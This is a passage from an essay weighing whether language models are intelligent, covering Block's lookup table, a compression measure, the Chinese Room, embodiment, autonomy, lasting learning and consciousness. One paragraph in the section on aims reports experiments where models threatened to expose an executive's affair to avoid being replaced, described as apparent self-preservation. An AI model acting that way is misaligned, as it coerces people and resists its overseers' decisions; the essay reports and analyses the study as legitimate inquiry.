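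However, a system can fall between a lookup table and a general method. Othello-GPT, the small network that learned to track a board, does so with many narrow rules that each cover a few situations. A language model with an enormous collection of such rules would be closer to Block's bag of tricks than to his table. This is a more realistic worry about current models, and answering it requires a way to tell storing answers from generalising.

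### Storing and generalising

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, proposes a measure that is meant to separate the two:

I = log N / C

Here N is the number of independent outputs a system can produce in response to different inputs, and C is the length in bits of a complete description of the system, including its stored data. Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help predict the other. Choi says that a system memorises if its description has to get longer as it covers more cases, and that it "knows" a domain if its description stays the same length while the number of independent outputs grows without limit.

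Multiplication is his main example. The lengths below are his rough estimates, and the scores follow from them using logarithms to base 2.

| System | Description length | Problems it can solve | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table for one-digit numbers | 700 bits | 100 | 0.009 |
| Table for numbers up to two digits | 70,000 bits | 10,000 | 0.0002 |
| School method, numbers up to two digits | 800 bits | 10,000 | 0.017 |
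| School method, numbers up to 100 digits | 800 bits | 10²⁰⁰ | 0.83 |

The larger table gets a lower score because each new answer takes up more space. The school method needs the one-digit table and a few rules for carrying, and it then works for numbers of any length. Block's machine scores about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, even if its conversations are limited to 100 words and its vocabulary to 10,000.

In Choi's definition, C depends on what is inside the system, so the definition isn't a black-box one. An electronic circuit that adds numbers of up to 64 bits gives the same sums as the pencil-and-paper method within that range. Choi says the method knows addition and the circuit only computes it, since adding longer numbers would require a bigger circuit.

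He nevertheless thinks that an interrogator can detect a general method from the outside. The interrogator asks for something too large for the system to have stored, such as the product of two very long numbers, and checks whether each step follows from the one before. Like Shieber's test, this works because a real system has limited storage. Both define intelligence by what happens inside the system and treat the outputs as evidence of it. Behavioural tests seem better suited to providing that evidence than to defining intelligence. But they are harder to use outside arithmetic. An interrogator who asks a model to explain quantum entanglement has no formula for checking the answer and needs expertise to judge whether the explanation makes sense and stops in the right place.

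Choi concludes that both language models and human brains know their domains, because each has a fixed description and can produce endless different outputs. This standard is too easy to meet, because a program that repeats whatever you type also has a short, fixed description and unlimited independent outputs, and so would count as knowing how to repeat. The measure also ignores whether outputs are correct, so a model that invents endless false facts can score as highly as one that gets them right. Choi accepts this and treats correctness as a separate question. The distinction between storing and generalising is sound, but a high score shows only that a system isn't a lookup table.

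### The Chinese Room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued against the idea that a computer could understand something just by running the right program. He imagined himself, knowing no Chinese, locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He compares the shapes of the symbols, follows the rules and passes out other symbols, which are excellent answers. The people outside think they are talking to a native speaker, but he doesn't understand a word. A computer running the same program would do only what he does, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

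Searle's argument covers many more systems than Block's because it applies however sophisticated the room's rulebook is, while Block's verdict depends on how simple his machine is. The rulebook would have to be quite sophisticated, since, as Choi points out, someone could ask the room to add any two numbers, and a finite rulebook could only handle that with a method of addition, not just a list of sums. The room also differs from Bender and Koller's octopus, which fails when someone asks about a bear, because Searle allows that all the room's answers are right.

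The best-known response is the systems reply. Its defenders grant that Searle doesn't understand Chinese but argue that he is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and his notes, and that the whole system does understand. After all, no single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese.

Searle answers that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, even outside the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese, so he concludes that the system wouldn't either.

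This answer assumes that if the system were inside Searle, he would share its understanding. A defender of the systems reply can deny that. Searle's answers in English would draw on everything he knows, while his answers in Chinese would draw only on the memorised rules. He could have two separate sets of abilities, and his reports in English would be evidence about only one of them. Searle found this absurd, but our sense of what is absurd may be unreliable here. Running a model with eight billion parameters takes roughly 16 billion multiplications and additions for each token. At one operation a second, Searle would need about 500 years to produce a single token. Most of us picture a man with a few slips of paper, and our reaction to that picture is poor evidence about a process on this scale.

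Even if Searle is right about understanding, the room could still be intelligent. Suppose the rulebook is for chess and the symbols stand for positions and moves. The man has no skill at chess and doesn't know he is playing a game, but the room beats grandmasters, so it would be odd to deny that it plays well. Unlike Jones, the man isn't copying a better player's moves, because he computes each move from the rules as the game goes on.

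Searle's Chinese room can summarise a story, answer new questions about it and correct a mistake, so it has what Lin calls functional understanding. On most functional definitions, this would be strong evidence of intelligence. Searle's argument counts against the room's intelligence only if an intelligent system must grasp the meaning of what it says. Many people would accept that premise, but the thought experiment doesn't support it. Block believed that some symbol-manipulating systems with a person inside would be intelligent if the causal relations among their states matched those among ours.

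Choi tries to answer Searle more directly. Searle's argument assumes that syntax, the rules for manipulating symbols, is not sufficient for meaning. Choi defines meaning within a domain as choosing and ordering operations so that the outputs are correct. Correct syntax is then sufficient for meaning by definition, wherever there is a standard of correctness. But Searle meant something else by "meaning", and Choi concedes that he is offering a competing framework, not a refutation on Searle's own terms.

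### "It only predicts the next word"

Language models produce one token at a time, so it is roughly true that they predict the next word. People often dismiss them for doing only that. But a novelist types one letter at a time and still does more than choose letters, so producing text in small units doesn't show that the process behind it is simple.

If the remark is about what happens inside the model, it commits what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, because a training objective doesn't determine what a model learns to meet it. Natural selection likewise favoured brains that helped our ancestors reproduce, but those brains can also solve equations.

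How a model was built still matters. Millière and Buckner accept that some limits follow from a model's design before any training, because complexity theory can show that certain kinds of transformer can't perform certain computations without extra steps. They also warn against making too much of abilities that the training data easily explains, such as suggesting plausible chess moves after being trained on thousands of games. So a critic can argue from a model's design or data, but has to go beyond "it only predicts the next word" and connect them to something specific that the model can't do.

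### Does a known mechanism leave anything to explain?

Chen and colleagues judge people and language models by the same behavioural standard. Vannacci (2026), replying in a letter to *Nature* titled *AI and the human mind*, objects that only the human mind is a black box. He argues that our concept of intelligence comes from human beings, and that we have no explanation for what they do other than intelligence. He considers the "statistical optimization of token prediction" a sufficient explanation for what a language model does. To establish that a machine has general intelligence, he would want evidence that its known mechanism can't fully account for its behaviour.

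A mechanism and an ability can usually both explain the same behavior, though. The physics of a calculator's circuits fully explains why it displays 85 when someone enters 47 + 38. The calculator also added the two numbers, and this explains why it would have given the right answer for 48 + 38 too, which a list of voltages doesn't make obvious.

Vannacci's requirement is also impossible for any machine to meet. Everything a computer does follows from its mechanism, so if a description of the mechanism couldn't account for some behaviour, the description would be faulty. By the same requirement, we would no longer count as intelligent if neuroscientists completely explained the human brain. Vannacci could answer that human beings need no such evidence because the concept of intelligence comes from them. But then we would be exempt because of our role in defining the word, not because we don't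 know how brains work. Block's Martians didn't supply the concept either, and they would still be intelligent after their scientists had fully explained how they work.

Vannacci's argument also requires engineers to know more about language models than they do. They know how they trained a model and which calculations it performs, but usually not what method those calculations implement. Developers trained both GPT-3.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to predict tokens, but only Gemini solved any of Corrêa and colleagues' planning problems. Because "trained to predict tokens" describes both models equally well, it can't explain why Gemini succeeded, and we would need to know what Gemini learned to do.

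Learning how a system works can undermine the claim that it is intelligent. If we opened a brilliant conversationalist and found Aunt Bertha's replies on tape, we would stop calling it intelligent, just as we do with Jones when we learn how he plays chess. In both cases, the thinking happened somewhere else. Vannacci would have a strong case if researchers found something similar in language models, but the mere fact that a model has a mechanism is no reason to expect that they will.

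### Imitation and the real thing

In *The Illusion of AGI*, Salvaggio argues that companies have turned a philosophical test into a design brief. Turing and his successors looked for signs of thought in a machine's behaviour. Engineers then built language models to produce those signs, so Salvaggio considers it circular to judge the models by them. A model that passes the bar exam behaves *as if* it knows the law, but concluding that it does know the law requires a further inference.

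Preparing for a test doesn't make it worthless if passing still requires the ability being tested. Driving instructors prepare their pupils for the driving test, and those who pass can usually drive, because it is hard to fake driving through real traffic. Salvaggio seems to accept this for programming, where the code either runs or doesn't. He grants that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that codes. His suspicion is more convincing where the only standard is a reader's impression, because training on people's rankings can reward an answer for sounding thoughtful whether or not it is.

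The philosopher Edward Feser compares artificial intelligence to stage magic. A conjuror who gets better at tricks doesn't get any closer to real magic, and Feser thinks that a computer that gets better at seeming intelligent gets no closer to being intelligent. The comparison works only if a system can imitate intelligence without having it. Some simulations do lack what they imitate, such as a simulated storm, which makes nothing wet, but a simulated calculator really does add. Similarly, when a model produces a valid proof of an open conjecture, the proof is real, unlike a conjuror's trick of sawing someone in half.

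Block offers a harder case near the end of his paper, a robot with a complete description of your neurons. When someone asks it a question, it calculates how your neurons would respond and gives the answer you would have given. Unlike a lookup table, the robot doesn't need more storage as the conversation gets longer. Block suggests that it works out what you would think without thinking anything itself, though he admits that his argument for this is incomplete.

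If he is right, the robot is a problem for functionalism as well as behaviourism, because it might have all the right inner organisation and still lack intelligence. But it is much harder to be sure about the robot than about the table. If the calculation follows every neuron, something in it changes whenever one of your beliefs would change, and affects the robot's other states and answers as the belief would affect yours. A functionalist would say that having the belief is just having a state that works this way. A critic who disagrees has to say what the robot is missing, and can no longer point to answers that someone else wrote in advance.

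## Does intelligence need a body, aims of its own, lasting learning or consciousness?

In September 2026 Sara Talpos of *Undark* asked five experts whether AI could ever match human intelligence. Most of them treated AI and human intelligence as fundamentally different, but Downes complains that they don't explain how they differ. Critics of language models usually suggest that the difference is a body, aims of one's own, lasting learning, or consciousness.

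People have bodies, aims of their own, lasting learning and consciousness, but that doesn't make these four things parts of intelligence. Nearly everyone who can read learned at school, yet school isn't part of reading, because a child who learned at home can read just as well. Each of the four could be only a way people come to be intelligent, as school is for reading, or it could be part of intelligence, as recognising words is part of reading.

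### A body

Antipov summarises an example from Melanie Mitchell, one of the five, about a broken dishwasher. ChatGPT explains how to fix it and recommends pressing the red button to the left of the door, but there are two red buttons. A person would look at the machine, compare it with the instructions and probably work out which button to press. A model that can write the instructions might not be able to apply them in an unfamiliar kitchen.

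The owner could send the model a photograph, and a current model might well pick the right button. But the owner would have done part of the job by deciding that a photograph would help and choosing where to point the camera. Tellex and Watkins (2026), in *Elephants Still Don't Play Chess*, consider such information-gathering the key to a robot's success. Early chess programs received the position of every piece as input, whereas a robot has to move around and look to get the information it needs. Brown University's *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets* therefore rejects language without a body as a sufficient test of intelligence, and compares language models to calculators for words.

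Chen and colleagues reply with their examples of Stephen Hawking and the alien that communicates only by radio, and add a brain kept alive in a vat. Will Conner, commenting at Daily Nous, thinks this misses the point. As he understands it, people ask for a body because general intelligence requires getting feedback from an environment and adapting to it. Hawking had a body and got such feedback all his life, and the alien gets it from the replies to its messages. The examples show that an intelligent being doesn't have to move much, but not that it could do without feedback.

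Conner's version is the better argument, but it no longer implies that intelligence needs a body. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue in detail that it does not. They define intelligence as having motivation, being able to predict, understanding causes and learning from experience. They argue that motivation, causal understanding and learning need *grounding*, which ties symbols to something outside them that behaves consistently. A coding agent has grounding when it runs a program, gets an error message and changes the code, because whether the program crashes does not depend on what the model predicted. Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023), in *Glamour muscles*, similarly see no difference in principle between choosing actions in physical space and choosing them in a more abstract space such as language.

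Ma and Narayanan acknowledge that their conclusion depends on their definitions, and that adding skill with physical objects to the list would reverse it. They also expect artificial intelligence to arise first in systems with bodies, because it is hard to build a digital environment as rich as the physical world.

A more ambitious argument comes from Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who deny that a computer could cope with the world as we do. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, reconstructs it in four steps:

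1. No computer can model certain complex systems accurately enough to be reliable.
2. We cope with the world.
3. If our brains were computers, we could cope only by modelling some of those systems accurately.
4. So our brains are not computers.

Landgrebe and Smith think we cope by "coupling" with these systems instead. A sailor can't calculate the next gust, for example, but feels the boat lean and lets out the sail. Simon rejects the argument, and its third step does look wrong. A computer autopilot keeps a boat on course by correcting small errors as they occur, without an accurate model of the wind. Coupling may be necessary for sailing, but a computer can do it, and it has little to do with proving theorems.

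Some critics object that much human knowledge never gets into text. A commenter at Leiter Reports says law professors find that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. He attributes this to the models learning from written judgments, which leave out some of the judges' real reasons. This gap is serious, but it comes from a lack of experience in courts, so a robot that had never worked in one would have it too.

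Language models did badly when developers gave them robot bodies, at least in 2025. In Andon Labs' *LLM robots can't pass butter*, language models controlled an office robot and showed "very little practical intelligence". The best model completed about 40% of the work, compared with about 95% for people. Newer models may do better, and some robot failures come from poor communication between the model that plans and the one that controls movement.

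Under Chen and colleagues' definition, this weakness counts against the models if controlling a body is a cognitive task, but it doesn't show that intelligence needs a body. Another of Mitchell's examples suggests that hands matter less than we might think. Someone who can't repair a car can find a good mechanic, explain the fault and agree on a price, all by phone. Mitchell thinks AI systems are well behind people at social tasks like this. In the Santa Fe Institute's *Looking at AGI through the lens of natural intelligence* (2026), she says cognitive scientists think of intelligence as "much broader than just solving tasks". Social skill is plausibly part of intelligence, and a system without a body could have it.

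### Aims of its own

If the dishwasher were also leaking onto the floor, a person who came to press the button would probably notice the puddle and turn off the water without being asked. Conner finds it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals like this in new situations and adapt its actions to achieve them.

Chen and colleagues grant that current models don't form independent goals or act unprompted. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that answers accurately but only when asked. They argue that such a system would be intelligent, so intelligence doesn't require autonomy. Conner says he would press a student for much more argument than this.

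In the 1980s the French neurologist Dominique Laplane described patients with damage deep in the brain who would sit for hours doing nothing. When someone prompted them, they could hold a conversation and score normally on intelligence tests. They had lost most of their drive to act, but it would be strange to say that they also lost their intelligence and regained it each time someone prompted them. This suggests that drive isn't part of intelligence. But like the patients with aphasia, they had acquired their abilities before the damage, so their cases don't show that a mind could develop without drive.

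The oracle example also conflates recognising worthwhile goals with being inclined to pursue them. If someone asked the oracle what needed attention in the kitchen, it would have to mention the puddle, so it could recognise a worthwhile goal without being inclined to pursue it. Recognising such goals does seem to be part of intelligence, since we would think less of an adviser who couldn't do it, but the inclination to pursue them seems to be a matter of motivation. Ma and Narayanan make a similar distinction. They require an intelligent agent to have goals but allow a person to set them, and they class the ability to create new goals autonomously as a human trait.

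Alison Gopnik's research on children gives the best reason to doubt that the two can be separated so neatly. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Presidential Column*, she describes children as active learners who "do things to the world to find out more about it". A small child may spend hours dropping things and opening boxes with no task to complete, and learn things that repeating what had worked before would not teach. In an interview on the physicist Sean Carroll's site Preposterous Universe, Gopnik calls this "explore" intelligence and contrasts it with "exploit" intelligence, which uses what one already knows to get results.

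Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes her account of an experiment that compared four-year-olds with AI models. The children saw on-screen machines that lit up for certain combinations of virtual blocks, with a different rule for each machine. The children worked out the rules after a few trials. The language models of the time failed, but they had to work from written descriptions of what had happened and couldn't try combinations themselves.

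Models have since become much better at this kind of exploration. The ARC-AGI-3 games gave players no instructions or goal, and GPT-6 Astra learned most levels in fewer actions than the median human tester. But somebody had set the model to play, whereas a child explores a box without being told that boxes matter, and might learn something that becomes useful years later. High scores on games can't show whether a model would explore unprompted, because a score requires a task. A better test would leave an agent alone in a new environment with no instructions, then measure whether it had learned anything that helped with tasks there.

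How agents act without a prompt depends partly on trivial details of their software. A developer can set a timer to restart a model every hour, and it will then act without anyone typing a request. Agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, post in roughly this way. This makes them less dependent on prompts, but it doesn't show that they have aims of their own, because their owners set them up to take part.

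Agents clearly form goals within a task. An agent fixing a program may decide to write a test first, then drop that plan when the test exposes a different fault. Another commenter at Leiter Reports argues that skill requires an agent to represent itself as doing one thing in order to bring about another. He sees no barrier in principle to an AI system doing so, whether or not it is conscious. Claude showed a small example of behaviour with this structure when it chose words that led up to a planned rhyme.

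It is harder to say whether any model has final goals that nobody gave it. Experiments have shown models attempting blackmail, though one commenter at Daily Nous, replying to a question about such reports, says he knows of none. In 2025 Anthropic placed models in an invented company, where they read emails saying that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace them. Many threatened to expose him, and some did so even when the replacement would have pursued the same goal. This looks like an aim of self-preservation that nobody assigned. It could also come from imitating stories in which machines resist being switched off, and the researchers had designed the scenario to leave few other options.

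Gopnik doubts that these systems are agents. The Templeton Foundation reports that she rejects the comparison with the golem, a clay figure from Jewish legend that comes to life and gets out of control. *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (Gopnik, 2026) presents the golem alongside two other images, a digital child and a pot of stone soup. In the folk tale, visitors promise to make soup from a stone, and the villagers supply everything that gives it flavour. The soup comparison fits training text well, since people wrote it, but it fits less well with models that have found proofs nobody had written.

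### Learning that lasts

A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training. A model can learn a new rule from its prompt, but doing so doesn't change its weights. An employee who forgot every morning what she had learned the day before would be hard to work with, however clever she was. Critics conclude that a system with this limitation lacks something essential to intelligence.

Much of a person's intelligence can survive severe amnesia. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could hardly form new memories of facts or events, but he still scored above average on an intelligence test. David Duffy, writing at Daily Nous, compares language models to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, another memory disorder, and doubts that such deficits rule out general intelligence. The comparison is fair as long as we remember that Molaison had been learning for 27 years before his operation,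 just as a model learns during training. Neither case suggests that a system could become intelligent without ever retaining anything.

Developers can also give a model a memory outside its weights. Ma and Narayanan imagine an agent that has to earn money on the internet. It keeps files, writes its own tools, tracks which kinds of work pay best and asks a cooperative person to do things it can't, such as verifying an identity. They define learning as changing one's "internal or external states" in response to experience, so updating a file counts as learning.

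Notes preserve facts better than skills. A model that reads "the client prefers short reports" can act on it at once. But nobody becomes good at chess by rereading notes on a thousand lost games before each move, and a model may not either. If an agent can turn a skill into a program, it can keep that skill in a file, but many skills, such as judging whether a website is dull, are hard to write down this way. Molaison had almost the opposite problem. Over several days he got better at tracing a star while watching his hand in a mirror, although he didn't remember practising.

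The obvious alternative is to keep training the weights. The difficulty is that the same weights serve many abilities, so changes that lower the loss on new material can ruin performance on old material. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. One remedy is to mix old examples with the new ones. Another, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind proposed in 2017, makes it costly to change weights that matter to earlier tasks. For each weight *w*, it adds a penalty to the loss:

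penalty = (λ/2) × F × (*w* − *w*₀)²

Here *w*₀ is the weight's value after the earlier training, F is an estimate of how sensitive the old abilities are to that weight, and λ sets how strongly to protect those abilities. With λ = 2, moving a weight by 0.5 adds a penalty of 1.0 if F is 4, but only 0.01 if F is 0.04. Training therefore tends to store new material in weights that hardly affect the old abilities, but such weights become scarcer as the system learns more.

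In 2025 Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT trained a model to write its own study notes on a passage and then update its weights on those notes. Its accuracy at answering questions about the passage without seeing it rose from about 33% to 47%. But later updates weakened what it had learned from earlier ones. Developers also have practical reasons for caution, because a single model that learned from all its users could pass one person's secrets to another or learn false claims from people trying to mislead it.

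Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, in *AI Is Evolving — And Changing Our Understanding Of Intelligence*, both of them executives at Google, regard the split between training and use as a temporary stage and expect AI systems to learn continuously. If they are right, this objection concerns one generation of systems. For now, its force depends on the definition:

| Definition | Does learning have to last? |
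|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Yes, for a full score. Storing new memories is worth 10 points out of 100, and they regard rereading old text as a workaround. |
| Ma and Narayanan | Yes, but changes to outside files count. |
| Sritriratanarak and Garcia | No. Lasting gains raise the score, but a system with any one of their three abilities is partly intelligent. |
| Legg and Hutter | Only as long as the agent is acting in a given environment, though that may be a very long time. |
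| Chollet | The system must acquire new skills, but his formula has no term for keeping them. |
| Ng | No. A model with frozen weights can be fully intelligent. |

Ma and Narayanan's definition and Hendrycks and colleagues' full standard thus require lasting learning. Anandkumar's definition may too, if "adapting" means adapting permanently. An agent that keeps good files could meet Ma and Narayanan's definition, but not Hendrycks and colleagues' standard. Lasting learning matters more for work than for most definitions of intelligence, because a job that lasts for years depends on thousands of small lessons, few of which anyone writes down.

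### Weights, running copy or conversation?

Suppose a user tells a model that a zimon is a kind of hat, and the model uses the word correctly from then on. Whether "it" has learned the word depends on what we are talking about:

- The weights haven't learned it. They are a file, which the conversation didn't change.
- A running copy is a computation on particular chips. It may last only a few seconds, and another machine may produce the next reply.
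- The conversation, meaning the weights together with the text so far, has learned the word and will keep it until the conversation ends.
- An agent that saves the definition to a file may still be able to use it next month.

The commenter at Leiter Reports who doubted that "an LLM" is a definite thing suggests that all this activity could be one long string of electrical events, whereas we have good physical reasons to distinguish Kant from Marx. But we also have a good reason to distinguish two conversations with an LLM, since nothing in one affects the other. If a user explains zimons in the first, the LLM still won't be able to say what they are in the second.

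For most questions about intelligence, we should judge the weights together with the particular software that runs them. A benchmark score averages many separate runs to predict how a new run would do, and all those runs share the same weights and software. For questions about memory or long-term aims, the agent with its files is a better candidate, because it lasts longer than a single run and has its own history. Confusion arises when someone credits one system with what another can do, for example by saying that a model learns from its users because learning occurs within a conversation.

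### Consciousness

Baxter, in *What do we mean by the word ‘Intelligence’?*, accepts that a system could be highly capable without any inner life, but he suspects that the ordinary meaning of "intelligent" already includes having experience. He adapts the philosopher Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees red, she seems to learn something new. In Baxter's view, AI is like Mary in the room, except that it has no experience of anything.

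The example works against Baxter in one respect. Jackson describes Mary as brilliant while she is still in the room, so what she learns on leaving doesn't seem to be what made her intelligent. She does have other experiences, though, so the case doesn't settle whether a being with none could be intelligent. Baxter also argues that if only outputs mattered, we would have to call a thermostat intelligent, and that we don't because we sense something is missing. A functional definition already accounts for what is missing, since a thermostat can do only one thing, and it would still be unintelligent if it had conscious experiences.

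In his interview with Arnold, the philosopher Tim Crane agrees that having a mind at all requires being an organism with a point of view, perhaps a single one. Hundreds of thousands of people may be prompting the same model at any moment, and its answers express so many different perspectives that we would suspect some kind of breakdown if they all came from one person.

This is a good argument against treating the weights as a single mind. It is a weaker argument against treating a conversation as one, since a conversation usually keeps to one perspective. But a conversation is also an odd candidate for having a point of view, because a user can go back, change an earlier message and continue both versions. That would create two points of view that share the history before the changed message.

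Even if no language model has a mind in Crane's sense, one may still be intelligent in a functional sense. Crane distinguishes consciousness from intelligence, saying that pain belongs to our consciousness but not to our intelligence. To exclude the models, he also needs the claim that intelligence requires a mind. That claim follows from his view that intelligence is a quality of thinking, if only something with a mind can think. A functionalist will deny that thinking requires a point of view, and the models' performance cannot resolve that disagreement.

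The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2026) argues in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. On this view, known as biological naturalism, a computer could reproduce everything a person says and still feel nothing, because it isn't alive. That would be a strong reason to doubt that language models are conscious, but it would be a reason to doubt their intelligence only if intelligence requires consciousness.

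Some patients with damage to the visual part of the brain can point to objects they say they can't see. This ability, called blindsight, is some evidence that intelligence can occur without consciousness in people, but it shows only that a fairly simple ability can operate without reported experience. When people write a proof or plan a journey, they are awake and aware of much of what they are doing, so human cases leave open whether consciousness helps to produce our most flexible thinking or merely accompanies it. If it does help, a machine might still do the same work by other means.

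Nobody knows how to test whether current models are conscious, and asking them doesn't help much. A commenter at Leiter Reports points out that developers train models to deny being conscious, so their denials aren't evidence either way. He adds that experimental lie detectors sometimes classify these denials as lies, though the detectors aren't very reliable yet. A model's claim to be conscious would be no more convincing, because its training text includes many people's descriptions of their own experiences.

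The same uncertainty applies to moral status, which an intelligent system need not have. A system that proves theorems but has no experiences may have no interests that we could harm. Some philosophers think that desires would be enough for moral status even without experience, in which case a system's aims would matter more to its moral status than its ability to prove theorems. One commenter at Leiter Reports argues from moral status to intelligence. He predicts that society will refuse to treat language models as moral patients because doing so would be inconvenient, and concludes that they don't have human intelligence. But the inconvenience of treating a system as a moral patient isn't evidence about what it can do or feel.
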